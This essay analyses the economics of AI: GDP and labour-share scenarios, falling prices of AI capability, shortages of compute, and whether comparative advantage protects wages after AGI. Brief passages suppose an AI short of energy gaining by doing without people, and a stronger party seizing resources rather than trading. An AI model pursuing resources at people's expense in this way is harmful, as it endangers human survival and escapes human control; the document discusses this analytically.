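| Share of AI use that replaces people instead of assisting them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
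| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year, the labour share would be 60 percent and unemployment 3.8 percent.

The scenarios differ widely because their assumptions are multiplied together. AI's effect on productivity is roughly the labour share times the values in the first three rows of the table, with the productivity gain expressed as a logarithm. In the substantial scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. Each of the three AI terms is 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, which makes the productivity effect 20 times as large. GDP rises by more than productivity because businesses also invest in more machines.

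The labour share falls mainly because AI replaces workers. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the economy's tasks and replaces people in nine tenths of them, so workers lose 27 percent of their tasks. That alone would reduce the labour share from 60 to about 44 percent. The remaining human tasks then become more expensive relative to the automated ones, which shifts some income back to workers, while a higher return on scarce capital takes some away.

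Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Pay is 11.5 percent lower than without AI in cognitive occupations and 34 percent higher in other occupations. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP could restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else better off.

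Even in this scenario, machine intelligence is not abundant, because a task that AI takes over from a person still costs about 45 percent as much as before. If the same tasks became almost free, the model's equations imply a labour share of about 56 percent once displaced workers had found new jobs, because the owners of something nearly free earn little from it. Capital's share rises most when AI is good enough to replace people but still expensive to run.

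The model by Korinek and colleagues cannot show whether automated AI research would accelerate growth. They choose the speed of AI progress, so any effect of AI on its own development is already part of their assumptions. They let AI raise spending on ordinary research, but even in the extreme scenario this increases the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because research budgets rise with GDP and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. They describe the result as probably a lower bound.

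Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) also objects that the model calculates what the economy can produce but not whether anyone can afford to buy it. People who lose their jobs spend less, which could put other people out of work. This matters most in the extreme scenario, where almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Output in that scenario could rise by much less than the model's 32 percent unless government spending or investment made up for the lost demand.

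### The case against double-digit growth

Some people at AI companies expect growth at least as fast as the extreme kind. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists several such forecasts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for an economy that doubles in size, which would mean 100 percent growth if it happened within a year. Conversable Economist, however, uses the weak-link argument to predict that AI's effect on growth will stay modest for at least a decade or two.

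In the extreme scenario, growth reaches about 15 percent by 2030, the top of Amodei's range. That would require AI to spread very quickly. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work, so AI was involved in 1.4 percent of tasks. In the extreme scenario, this share rises to 30 percent in three and a half years.

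The investment required is just as daunting. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI, which means growing about 14 percent a year from mid-2026. At the model's ratio of capital to output, that requires yearly investment of roughly 70 percent of US GDP, compared with 24 percent without AI. The substantial scenario needs more than a third of GDP. Foreign investors could provide some of the money, but the factories, power stations and data centres would still have to be built. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that capital supply in their model responds more strongly than past saving would suggest, and they test how much this matters in the extreme scenario.

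| How much more capital is available when its rental price rises by 1% | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% |
| 3% (main version) | +32% | +10% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% |

Scarce capital therefore reduces growth and can turn a gain for the average worker into a loss. It is a strong reason to doubt that growth will reach double digits by 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt it over 10 or 15 years, because that leaves much more time to build capital.

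Supporters of explosive growth can also reply that the machines might pay for themselves much faster than today's capital does. If an AI worker cost $15,000, Erdil and Besiroglu's figure, and replaced someone on an ordinary American salary, it would repay its cost within months, and the profits could pay for more AI workers. Better algorithms would also let existing chips do more work without new investment. Both replies are most convincing for cognitive work. For the economy to keep growing at 30 percent a year, construction, transport and energy would have to expand almost as quickly, which would take more than software.

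The forecasts also cover different periods. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth by 2100, so they could be right even if AI's effect stays modest for the next decade or two. Bayesian Investor's forecast of at least 30 percent by 2040 allows much less time for a slow start.

### What is visible so far

So far, the clearest effect of AI on US GDP comes from building data centres. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth, as Fortune (2025) reported. Furman warned against concluding that the economy would have stood still without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

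Imports are another reason to treat the 92 percent figure with caution. When an American company buys a server from abroad, GDP counts the purchase as investment but subtracts it as an import, so the two cancel out. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) cites research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed showing that AI-related products rose from 15 percent of US imports in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025. In the last three months of 2025, imports cancelled most of the boost to GDP from AI hardware.

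The boom also affects GDP through share prices, because people tend to spend more when their investments rise in value (the wealth effect). Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) attributed about a third of growth in late 2025 to AI investment and the wealth effect of technology shares together, and warned that both could reverse if investors lost confidence.

None of this shows that AI has made the economy more productive. A data centre adds to GDP while workers are building it, even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. Official productivity figures in the United States and other rich countries have barely picked up.

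In a paper described by the newsletter Import AI, economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada estimate that the US AI economy is growing by 2,000 percent a year. Such growth can barely show up in GDP if it starts from a small base. An industry that made up 0.01 percent of GDP and grew by 2,000 percent would add only 0.2 percent to GDP. GDP also leaves out most of the benefit when people use AI for unpaid tasks at home.

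Weak productivity data do not yet favour the modest scenario over the extreme one. With AI involved in 1.4 percent of tasks, Korinek and colleagues' formula implies a productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026 in all three scenarios, too little to detect reliably in national statistics. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. Data on AI use could distinguish the scenarios before GDP data can. At the start of 2028, AI would be involved in about 2 percent of the economy's tasks in the model's modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one.

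## Prices and supply of machine intelligence so far

Korinek and colleagues had to assume how much AI's work will cost. Current prices are easier to study because developers publish them, but estimates of how fast they are falling range from 40 percent a year to 900-fold a year, mostly because researchers measure different things.

Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The cost of a finished task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses, including those it produces while reasoning. In the table's invented example, some prices fall while others rise.

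| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best model | $10 | 100,000 | $1 | 1 million | $1 million |
| This year's cheap model, equally capable | $1 | 200,000 | $0.20 | 20 million | $4 million |
| This year's best model | $20 | 500,000 | $10 | 1 million | $10 million |

The same level of capability now costs a tenth as much per token and a fifth as much per task. But the best model costs ten times as much per task as last year's did, and total spending has risen from $1 million to $14 million.

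### The price of a fixed level of capability

The best-known estimate of how fast prices have fallen comes from Epoch AI, which in 2025 tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to 12 cents by December 2024. Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

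These figures probably overstate how quickly useful work became cheaper. Epoch left out reasoning models, which use many more tokens, and accepted trends based on as few as four prices. Developers may also have tuned small models to the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges these weaknesses and puts the fall in price at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

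One of its examples is FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Because the newer model cost roughly three times as much per token, the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also account for how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. They multiply that number by the lowest available price per token, then estimate how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Their main results cover only models that were cheaper or better than earlier ones.

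They also estimate the causes of the fall. Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so the price of access should stay close to cost. The fall in open-weight prices therefore mostly reflects better technology. If prices across all models fell more than open-weight prices, the difference suggests shrinking profit margins. The last three columns of the table multiply to the total, apart from rounding.

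| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Due to algorithms | Due to hardware | Due to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Software | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | | | |

The software estimate uses only 13 prices, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall. The causes of the price decline matter for the future because competition can lower a price only until it reaches cost, while better algorithms can keep lowering the cost itself. The average also combines very different rates. On the science test, the cost of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

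*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall in prices, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. Existing models became only about 7 percent cheaper a year. Most of the fall came from developers releasing better models at similar prices, and the price at constant capability did not fall from January to July 2026.

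*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into tiers and finds similar rates of decline. Token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (a fall of 47 percent a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (36 percent a year).

The estimates differ partly because they track different buyers. Epoch and Gundlach and colleagues track the price paid by a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. But even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than those in the other studies, so the choice of buyer doesn't explain the whole difference.

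Zhu also found no clear fall in the cost of completing a task. This conflicts with a 2026 estimate Zhu cites from Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But Zhu's evidence on tasks is weak. It relies on token counts that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured once in the summer of 2026, and it includes only 14 of the 87 models that define the lowest costs in Epoch's data. Zhu acknowledges that this evidence cannot be used to test Epoch's result.

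Zhu's work reveals a weakness in every estimate that depends on benchmark scores. Removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the apparent gaps between their capabilities. Under two of three statistical methods, this roughly halved the estimated fall in prices.

The best current estimate is that prices fall about 5- to 13-fold a year for a buyer willing to switch models, though only for the kinds of task that benchmarks cover. Prices were already falling quickly in 2023 and 2024, when people still did nearly all AI research, so the fall is not a sign of self-sustaining acceleration.

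### The best model and the finished task

Using the best available model has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. This trend is uncertain because each test had only five to seven record holders, and the data end in November 2025. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task testing its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

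Some of the progress at the frontier therefore came from spending more on each answer. On the science test, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as the overall trend. On the mathematics and software tests, higher spending made much less difference.

In 2026, buyers could save substantially by accepting less than the best AI. According to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, the leading coding agents cost over $4 per task in mid-2026, while a cheaper one cost under 50 cents. In November, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Fable 5.2 scored 65, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 and its Muse Ember scored 36, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Wonder.

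A cheap model may match an older flagship on most work but do much worse on some of it. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, with the company's flagship from the previous quarter. Luna did better on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work, but it scored 41 percent on a test of recalling details from very long texts, compared with 82 percent for the older model. Luna would therefore have been a poor substitute for a law firm that needs AI to search thousands of pages.

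The price of the model may also be a small part of the cost of the work. Suppose a person must spend $20 worth of time checking each attempt. Including checking, each success costs about $34 with a model that costs 50 cents per attempt and succeeds 60 percent of the time, but about $27 with one that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time.

### Why spending rises while prices fall

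If the price of AI falls tenfold and people use thirty times as much of it, they spend three times as much in total. Spending rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If only the price changed, the elasticity of demand in this example would be about 1.5, meaning that each 1 percent fall in price raises use by about 1.5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same tenfold fall in price would increase use only about threefold, and spending would fall by about two thirds.

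OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). If their average price then fell tenfold, revenue would rise to about $300 billion with a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, but fall to about $32 billion with an elasticity of 0.5. Developers planning new data centres are betting that demand will grow by more than prices fall.

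The price elasticity of demand for AI is hard to measure. The price of a given model rarely changes much, and a cheaper new model usually differs in quality too. Companies are also learning new ways to use AI, so they would probably use more of it even at constant prices. A developer could get a better estimate by offering randomly chosen customers a discount and comparing their use with everyone else's.

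Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens AI models process grows about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. Part of this growth comes from agents, which can read thousands of lines of code before writing a few, so the number of finished tasks may not be growing as fast.

Developers' costs are rising too. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These costs include developing new models, so they would have risen even if running each model had become cheaper.

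### What stays scarce

The supply of chips is growing much more slowly than the price of capability is falling. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. A dollar spent on chips buys 49 percent more performance each year, so most of the fall in the price of a given capability must come from better algorithms and smaller models.

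Epoch AI estimated how much AI the world could run by calculating how fast Nvidia's newest chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The chips installed by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens per request, they could produce only 500 million a second, because they would have to process and reread much more text for every token they produced. Epoch's rough estimate of demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so the chips could easily handle short requests but might not keep up with long ones.

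Epoch estimates that Meta's employees each used about 1 million output tokens a day. For requests of the length typical of coding agents, Nvidia's newest chips could have supplied each person on Earth with about 60,000 a day. These chips made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, so all chips together might have supplied 150,000 per person. At that rate, giving everyone as much as a Meta employee used would have taken about seven times the world's AI computing power.

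Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, which would close this gap in about a year and a half if demand per person and model size stayed the same. It later reported, in November 2026, that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. But if demand for tokens keeps growing tenfold a year, shortages will get worse.

Memory is one of the main limits. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, so people who never use AI are also paying for the shortage.

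Power and chip packaging, the process of joining processors and memory into a working unit, are scarce as well. The International Energy Agency says that delays in grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment limit data centre growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Even without such delays, a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Money could also run short. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by five of the largest data centre builders was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

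These shortages can slow the fall in the price of a fixed capability, but they would have to be severe to reverse it. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a task threefold a year, doubling the cost of chips would cancel only about eight months of progress. The best models are more exposed to shortages because each new one tends to need more compute. Epoch expected a shortage to raise the price of large models while everyday users moved to smaller ones.

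List prices can also stay the same during a shortage. Anthropic has lowered its usage limits at peak hours, which leaves the price per token unchanged but gives customers less. The flat prices that Zhu found in the first half of 2026 may therefore understate how scarce compute had become.

Some models are scarce because their developers choose not to sell them widely. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026 while Google offered it only to selected users. A month earlier, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. More chips would not have made either model available. Price indexes don't reflect this scarcity because a model that is not for sale has no price. If developers kept more of their best systems to themselves, published prices could keep falling while the gap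 widened between the best AI and what the public could use.

### Cheap followers and expensive leaders

Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge a high price for a given capability. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag has grown slightly since October 2025, and in cybersecurity it is six to seven months.

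Once an open-weight model catches up with closed models, the companies that host it compete on price. In August 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a strong open-weight model, cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). Companies that sell closed models also compete on price. The corresponding prices for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 are $1.25 and $4.25, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the model as part of the company's shift from open models to cheap closed ones.

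Only part of the premium for a leading model is profit. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Kimi's developer sells it close to cost. By these estimates, GPT-5.5 would still cost almost four times as much as Kimi if OpenAI sold it without any margin, probably because it is a much larger model. Competition could halve GPT-5.5's price, but a further fall would require more efficient models or cheaper chips.

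Many users already choose cheaper models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, 84 percent of tokens come from models below the state of the art, according to the investor Tunguz. The six most popular of these deliver about 77 percent of the leading models' performance for 2.5 percent of the cost of Claude Fable 5. Most of the money can still go to the leading models, however. If every cheaper model cost 2.5 percent as much per token, the remaining 16 percent of tokens would account for about 88 percent of spending.

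Faster AI progress could make the leaders' advantage more valuable. If capability improves twice as fast and open-weight developers remain four months behind, the gap in capability doubles. These developers might catch up sooner if they can also use AI to speed up their research, but the leaders have more compute and can use their best models before anyone else.

The data support abundance in the sense that a capability only the best models had a year ago is often available now at a small fraction of its original price. For open-weight models, that price is probably already close to the full cost of running them. But even these models could not yet supply everyone with as much AI as the heaviest users consume. The most capable systems are still expensive or unavailable, so machine intelligence is not abundant for work that requires the best systems.

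## Trade theory applied to people and machines

Companies that can buy machine intelligence cheaply may stop hiring people for the same work. People would still have a comparative advantage in some work, but how well they could live on that work would depend on what limits the supply of AI and whether they could still afford the land and energy they need.

### The argument from limited compute

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. An investor who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals. Similarly, the compute AI runs on is limited, so there is reason to leave some tasks to people, whose brains do not use it.

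In another of Smith's examples, some compute could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment would be worth $200. But the same compute could do $2,000 worth of engineering, so using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, and the human doctor should see the patient. Smith argues that this holds however much AI there is, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more of what AI does best, so the value of AI's time keeps rising.

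This last step is doubtful. The cost of using AI as a doctor depends on what the next unit of compute could earn elsewhere, not on what compute earns in its best use. Once there is enough compute for all the $2,000 engineering jobs, the next unit might earn only $50 in its best remaining use. The human doctor would then have to compete with an AI that offers a much better appointment for $50.

Maxwell Tabarrok makes a historical version of the argument in *AGI will not make labor worthless*. Over the past three centuries, population growth, transport and communications brought low-skilled workers into competition with millions of people who were better than them at every job, but the low-skilled workers' incomes still rose. Tabarrok explains that a skilled person who works on an assembly line can't also teach at a university, and he argues that AI will face limits of its own. Workers have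 received 50 to 60 percent of output for at least 200 years, although machines now do almost everything that people did in 1800.

A month later, Tabarrok (2025) argued in *What About The Horses?* that incomes rose mainly because technology and capital grew faster than the workforce, and that trade played a smaller role. The history is therefore evidence that wages can rise despite much stronger competition, but not that comparative advantage makes them rise.

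### A worked example

Suppose an AI system and a person can each analyze medical data and write care plans for patients. The AI is better at both.

| | Analyses per hour | Care plans per hour | Analyses given up per care plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The person gives up fewer analyses to make a care plan than the AI does, so the person has a comparative advantage in care plans despite working at a fortieth of the AI's speed.

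The person makes half a care plan in an hour. The AI could do that in a fortieth of an hour, or 90 seconds. If an hour of AI time costs $40, nobody will pay the person more than $1 for the hour. If the price of AI time falls to $4, the person can earn at most 10 cents. Comparative advantage has not changed and the two can still gain from trade, but the wage has fallen by 90 percent. The effect would be the same if the AI became ten times as fast at both tasks and still cost $40 an hour.

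Whether the person is worse off depends on what their pay can buy. AI-made goods also get cheaper. An analysis now costs 4 cents instead of 40, so an hour's pay still buys two and a half analyses. But AI cannot make land, and energy may stay expensive. The table adds a loaf of bread that at first costs $1, half for land and energy and half for AI labour.

| Price of an hour of AI time | Highest hourly wage | Analyses the wage buys | Loaves the wage buys |
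|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $10 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| $40 | $1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| $4 | $0.10 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

Smith expects something like the top row, in which AI's time becomes more valuable as the economy grows. Smith's critics expect the bottom row. They therefore disagree mostly about the price of AI time relative to land and energy, and comparative advantage has no bearing on that price.

### Restrepo's model of wages after AGI

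In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo works out where wages would settle in the long run. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot keep rising unless the amount of bottleneck work also rises or its price climbs without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or live performance.

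AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If AI did only half of the bottleneck work and left the rest to people, the limited number of people would hold back the whole economy. This is consistent with trade theory, in which each side specialises unless one country is much larger than the other. The larger country then makes both goods, and its costs set their prices. In the worked example, the AI would make care plans as well as analyses, and its costs would fix the price of a care plan at $2.

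If all work is bottleneck work, the economy ends up with a very simple form:

output = p × (Q + H)

Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and p is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker earns p times the compute needed to replace that worker. People in supplementary work earn less than this, because automating their jobs would otherwise be profitable.

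Workers' share of income is H / (Q + H), where Q is the amount of compute and H is the amount it would take to replace all workers. If Q is nine times H, workers receive 10 percent of income, and their share approaches zero as compute grows. The wage levels off rather than falling to zero, because each extra unit of compute adds the same amount to output and compute therefore keeps its price.

The labour share might take a while to fall this far. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. By those estimates, the computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion, their capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips now do, that would take 12 to 17 years. It could happen much sooner if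 AI needs less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced goods the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so in a competitive market they must earn at least as much outside it. The proof covers workers as a group, so some could still earn less. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If production needs land or energy, the zone without AI has to compete for them with the AI economy, and the proof fails. Restrepo thinks wages would not fall far even then, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

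The path to this outcome could be rough. If compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually, as each becomes worth the compute. If compute is plentiful but better algorithms are missing, each breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. Workers doing an essential task that AI couldn't yet do might be very well paid, but once AI learned it, their pay would drop immediately to the cost of replacing them.

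Restrepo's basic model includes no technical progress except in AI itself. In an extended version, AI also does scientific research, which makes all production more efficient. The equations then imply that wages keep rising, though more slowly than output. If compute grows by 10 percent a year and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, wages rise by 20 percent a year and output by 30 percent. Workers become much richer while their share of income falls towards zero. Growth does not explode in this version, because the model fixes the growth of compute in advance.

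### If there is more compute than work

Restrepo assumes that there is always useful work for another chip. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), the economist Luis Garicano describes an economy where that work can run out, because it has a limited number of opportunities, meaning tasks that are ready for AI to attempt. If a solved task is worth $100 and AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, each attempt is worth $80 on average.

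| | Price of compute | Who receives the income |
|---|---|---|
| More opportunities than compute | $80 per attempt | Owners of compute, and workers who save compute |
| More compute than opportunities, and AI can work alone | Zero | Mostly owners of the opportunities |
| More compute than opportunities, but every task needs a person | Zero | Workers |

When some chips stand idle, their owners undercut one another until the price of AI time falls to zero. In the worked example, the wage would then be zero too. If AI can work alone, the $80 goes to whoever controls the opportunity. People who can solve only the problems AI can solve lose their jobs, while those who can solve harder ones keep handling the cases it cannot.

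If every task still needs a person to make a judgement, take responsibility or do something physical, human time limits how much gets done. Everyone has work and all income goes to labour, although expertise earns a smaller premium because free AI supplies much of it. Garicano gives the example of radiology, where AI could beat radiologists on some tests by 2017, yet demand for radiologists and their wages are at all-time highs. Radiologists are still needed because scans vary too much in practice and someone has to be liable for mistakes. They could lose this protection if AI became more reliable and the law let it work without them.

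However, people can create new opportunities by turning a vague need into a task for AI, which involves specifying the job, supplying the data and arranging to check the result. If an attempt is worth $80 and preparing the task costs $30, people keep creating tasks until compute becomes scarce again. Compute then earns $50 per attempt, and human time has value too. If preparing a task costs $80 or more, nobody creates new ones and compute stays worthless. Smith's claim that demand will keep up with the supply of AI therefore depends on how cheaply people, or AI itself, can prepare new work for it.

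Compute is still scarce and expensive. Econlib (2026) argues that physics will help keep it scarce, because transistors can shrink only about another 140-fold before reaching the width of an atom. But if they shrank that much in both length and width, about 20,000 times as many would fit on a chip. This limit also does not apply to better algorithms, which account for most of the recent fall in the price of a given capability.

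### The cost of working with people

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* lists several practical problems that the simple theory leaves out. One is that an AI may take longer to explain a job to a person than to do it. In the worked example, an hour of human work saves the AI 90 seconds. If the AI needs more than 90 seconds to explain the task and check the result, the person is not worth hiring even for free.

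A reader of the essay replies that AI's time would be too valuable for ordinary jobs, because it could be developing fusion power or curing diseases. But explaining tasks to people and checking their work would take up that time too, so the problem remains. A more relevant reply is that people can often work for weeks from one set of instructions, or take their instructions from other people.

Human mistakes can also waste things worth more than the labour. Suppose a care plan written by a person is one percentage point more likely than the AI's to cause $300 of harm. The extra expected loss is $3, which is more than the $2 the AI would charge for the whole plan. The essay makes this point about surgery and driving, where few people would accept a worse result to save money on AI.

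Workers also need time to adapt. Smith recognises this danger and imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years. Medical schools would decline over that decade, and then AI's time would become too valuable to spend on medicine and the work would return to people.

### Wages and the cost of staying alive

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, explains how pay could fall below what it costs to keep a worker alive. Barnett treats AGI as an enormous increase in the number of workers. If factories and roads do not increase as quickly, each worker adds less to output and wages fall.

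How far wages fall depends heavily on what else grows. Suppose labour receives 60 percent of income, capital 30 percent and land 10 percent, with an elasticity of substitution of one between them. If AGI makes the workforce a thousand times larger and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94 percent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and doubling productivity would make up for that.

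But whether or not capital and productivity grow, an hour's pay would buy only a thousandth as much land as before, because rents would rise with output. People could then afford plenty of AI-made goods but not enough food, unless better farming greatly reduced the land needed for each meal.

Barnett expects innovation to keep wages up for many years, perhaps even after AGI is widespread. But eventually technology would approach its physical limits while land and energy stayed scarce. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds do not come from a model, and the 20-year forecast depends on AGI arriving soon and multiplying much faster than other capital.

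In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein compare an AI short of chips with one short of energy to show why it matters which resource AI runs short of. People don't need chips to live, so an AI short of chips can gain by paying them to maintain its servers. But because people need energy, an AI short of energy would do better without them if it could do the maintenance with less energy than a person needs to live.

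Smith agrees that people could be in trouble if AI's owners bid up the price of energy. Markets have had similar effects before. Farming businesses use most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s.

Part of Smith's answer is that something other than energy must be making compute expensive, because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years while energy prices have hardly changed. This is good evidence about the past, but it does not rule out an energy shortage once AI and robots can build chip factories.

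The other part of Smith's answer is that governments could limit the resources AI uses or tax its owners. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he added that it could be read as a case for some restriction on data centres, so that they never take too much of the land and energy people need. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that an argument that relies on government protection is no longer an argument from economics. The objection is fair, and Smith largely accepts it in his 2026 clarification.

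Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *Life after work* (2025) that most people would be much better off under full automation even if wages collapsed, because they could live on other income. Their company works on automating labour, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Whether it holds depends on who owns the machines or receives a share of the income from them.

### The horse analogy

Horses must also have had a comparative advantage in something, but motor vehicles still replaced them. Smith argues that this happened because horses took up city land and human labour that people could use more profitably for other things.

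Tabarrok gives three reasons why people might fare better than horses did. Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every task, while AI's lead over people varies greatly from one task to another. Unlike horses, people can use new technology. People also own the AI and will spend some of the gains on things that other people make.

The unevenness makes AI an imperfect substitute for human labour. Tabarrok notes that even workers with and without a degree have an elasticity of substitution of just under 2. At that elasticity, more machine labour can raise workers' total income, as long as machines do not take over more of their tasks. Tabarrok accepts that high wages are not guaranteed. He would worry most about fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which could replace many workers without making society much richer.

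But an imperfect substitute can improve. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that early tractors could not do everything a horse could. Even in 1940, most farms reported having horses or mules but no tractor, and only 5 percent reported having a tractor but no horses or mules. By 1950, the number of horses in the United States was 70 percent below its peak, and by 1960 it was 85 percent below. AI is now much better at programming than at physical work, but it could close that gap too.

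Ownership is a more lasting difference between people and horses. Horses owned nothing, so they could not claim a share of what tractors produced. People can benefit from AI even when their labour is worth little, if they keep the property they have.

### Trade or seizure

Trade theory assumes that the stronger side won't take what the other has, and compares only trading with not trading. Stuart Armstrong's *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows how much this assumption matters when one side is far more productive.

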